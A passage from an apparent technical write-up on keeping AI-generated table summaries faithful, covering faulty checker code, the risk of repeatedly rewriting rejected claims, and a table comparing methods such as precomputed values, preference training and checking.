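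Many of the wrong rejections came from faulty code. Some functions treated "most" as "all" and rejected a statement because of a single exception. Others rejected "X or Y" when only one part was true. In at least eight cases, the function reported no violations but still returned "false". For each model, the pipeline also lost between 5 and 22 of the 100 tables because the model ran out of tokens or its code failed. The tables were small and artificial, so real ones would probably cause more trouble.

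Rewriting a rejected claim is riskier than deleting it, because each new attempt is another chance for a false claim to pass. In these results, the code accepted about 8 per cent of false statements and 91 per cent of true ones. Suppose the model gets a particular claim wrong nine times out of ten, and the system rewrites it until the code accepts a version. If the code's errors are independent of the model's, about 45 per cent of the accepted versions will be false. It is safer to insert the value the code calculated, or to drop the claim after one or two failures.

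A check can also catch information the model added. For example, no function can test a claim about a sold-out crowd, so a system that rejects untestable claims will remove it. The system will also remove some vague but reasonable descriptions.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Needed for training | Needed for each summary | Effect on unsupported additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precomputed values | Ideally, the same fields in the training data | A program written for that kind of table | Little, unless the model was guessing the value |
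| Input repair | Ideally, repaired training tables | A person or script to correct the table | Almost none in Sundararajan and colleagues' study |
| Logical forms and reasoning traces | Examples with correct forms or traces | More tokens, and sometimes a larger model | Not measured separately |
| Preference training | References and generated bad examples | Nothing extra | Probably some, if the references are clean |
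| Reinforcement learning | A reward function and many outputs | Nothing extra, apart from any citations | Some, if unsupported claims lose reward |
| Checking and revising | Nothing | A reliable checker and time to run it | Large, if the system rejects untestable claims |

For a fixed kind of record, such as a box score, precomputed values are the obvious method to try first, because one program serves every game and the summariser can stay small. Checking is worth the extra work when a mistake could do harm, and the precomputed values make it easier. Preference training and reinforcement learning suit developers who summarise so many records that running a second model alongside the summariser is impractical, but so far these methods have been tested on tables only for one-sentence descriptions and question answering, not for long summaries.
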